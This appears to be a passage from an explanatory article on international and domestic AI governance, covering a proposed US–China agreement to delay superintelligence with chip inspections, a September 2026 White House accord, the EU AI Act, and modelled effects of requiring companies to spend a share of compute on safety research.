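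*Plan A* would have to last much longer than any of these examples. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would make the agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 and restart five years later, according to Gan. Each country would declare its compute. Inspectors would count chips, allow training only in data centres they had audited, and have to look for undeclared chips.

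A long agreement can outlast the governments that signed it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI (2026)* uses the 15-year Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as a comparison. The Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty expired, and the United States reached a new agreement with Russia. An agreement on AI should therefore settle in advance what happens to stored chips if one side leaves. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying limits on AI.

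### What companies have to do now

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't limit companies' speed or govern how they use freed compute. A company that halts one project could give all its chips to another capability project and still comply. The accord also sets no penalties, according to Gan.

Adding a safety minimum to the accord would help, but less than a limit on capability work. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its compute on safety research and could otherwise race as before, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent. If the companies also followed a common limit on capability work, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent.

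The European Union's AI Act, which is legally binding, unlike the accord, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. These duties could affect what a company does with freed chips, for example if a new project needed more testing. But neither the Act nor the accord specifies how a developer must divide its compute between uses, and the Act doesn't stop a company from moving the chips to other capability work.

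The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down, though some of the group's proposals may need approval from Congress. It recommends trying a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent first. Companies could also start telling outside assessors how they divide their compute, which would let the assessors check where the chips went after a halt. The group doubts many would do so voluntarily, because it would put them at a competitive disadvantage.
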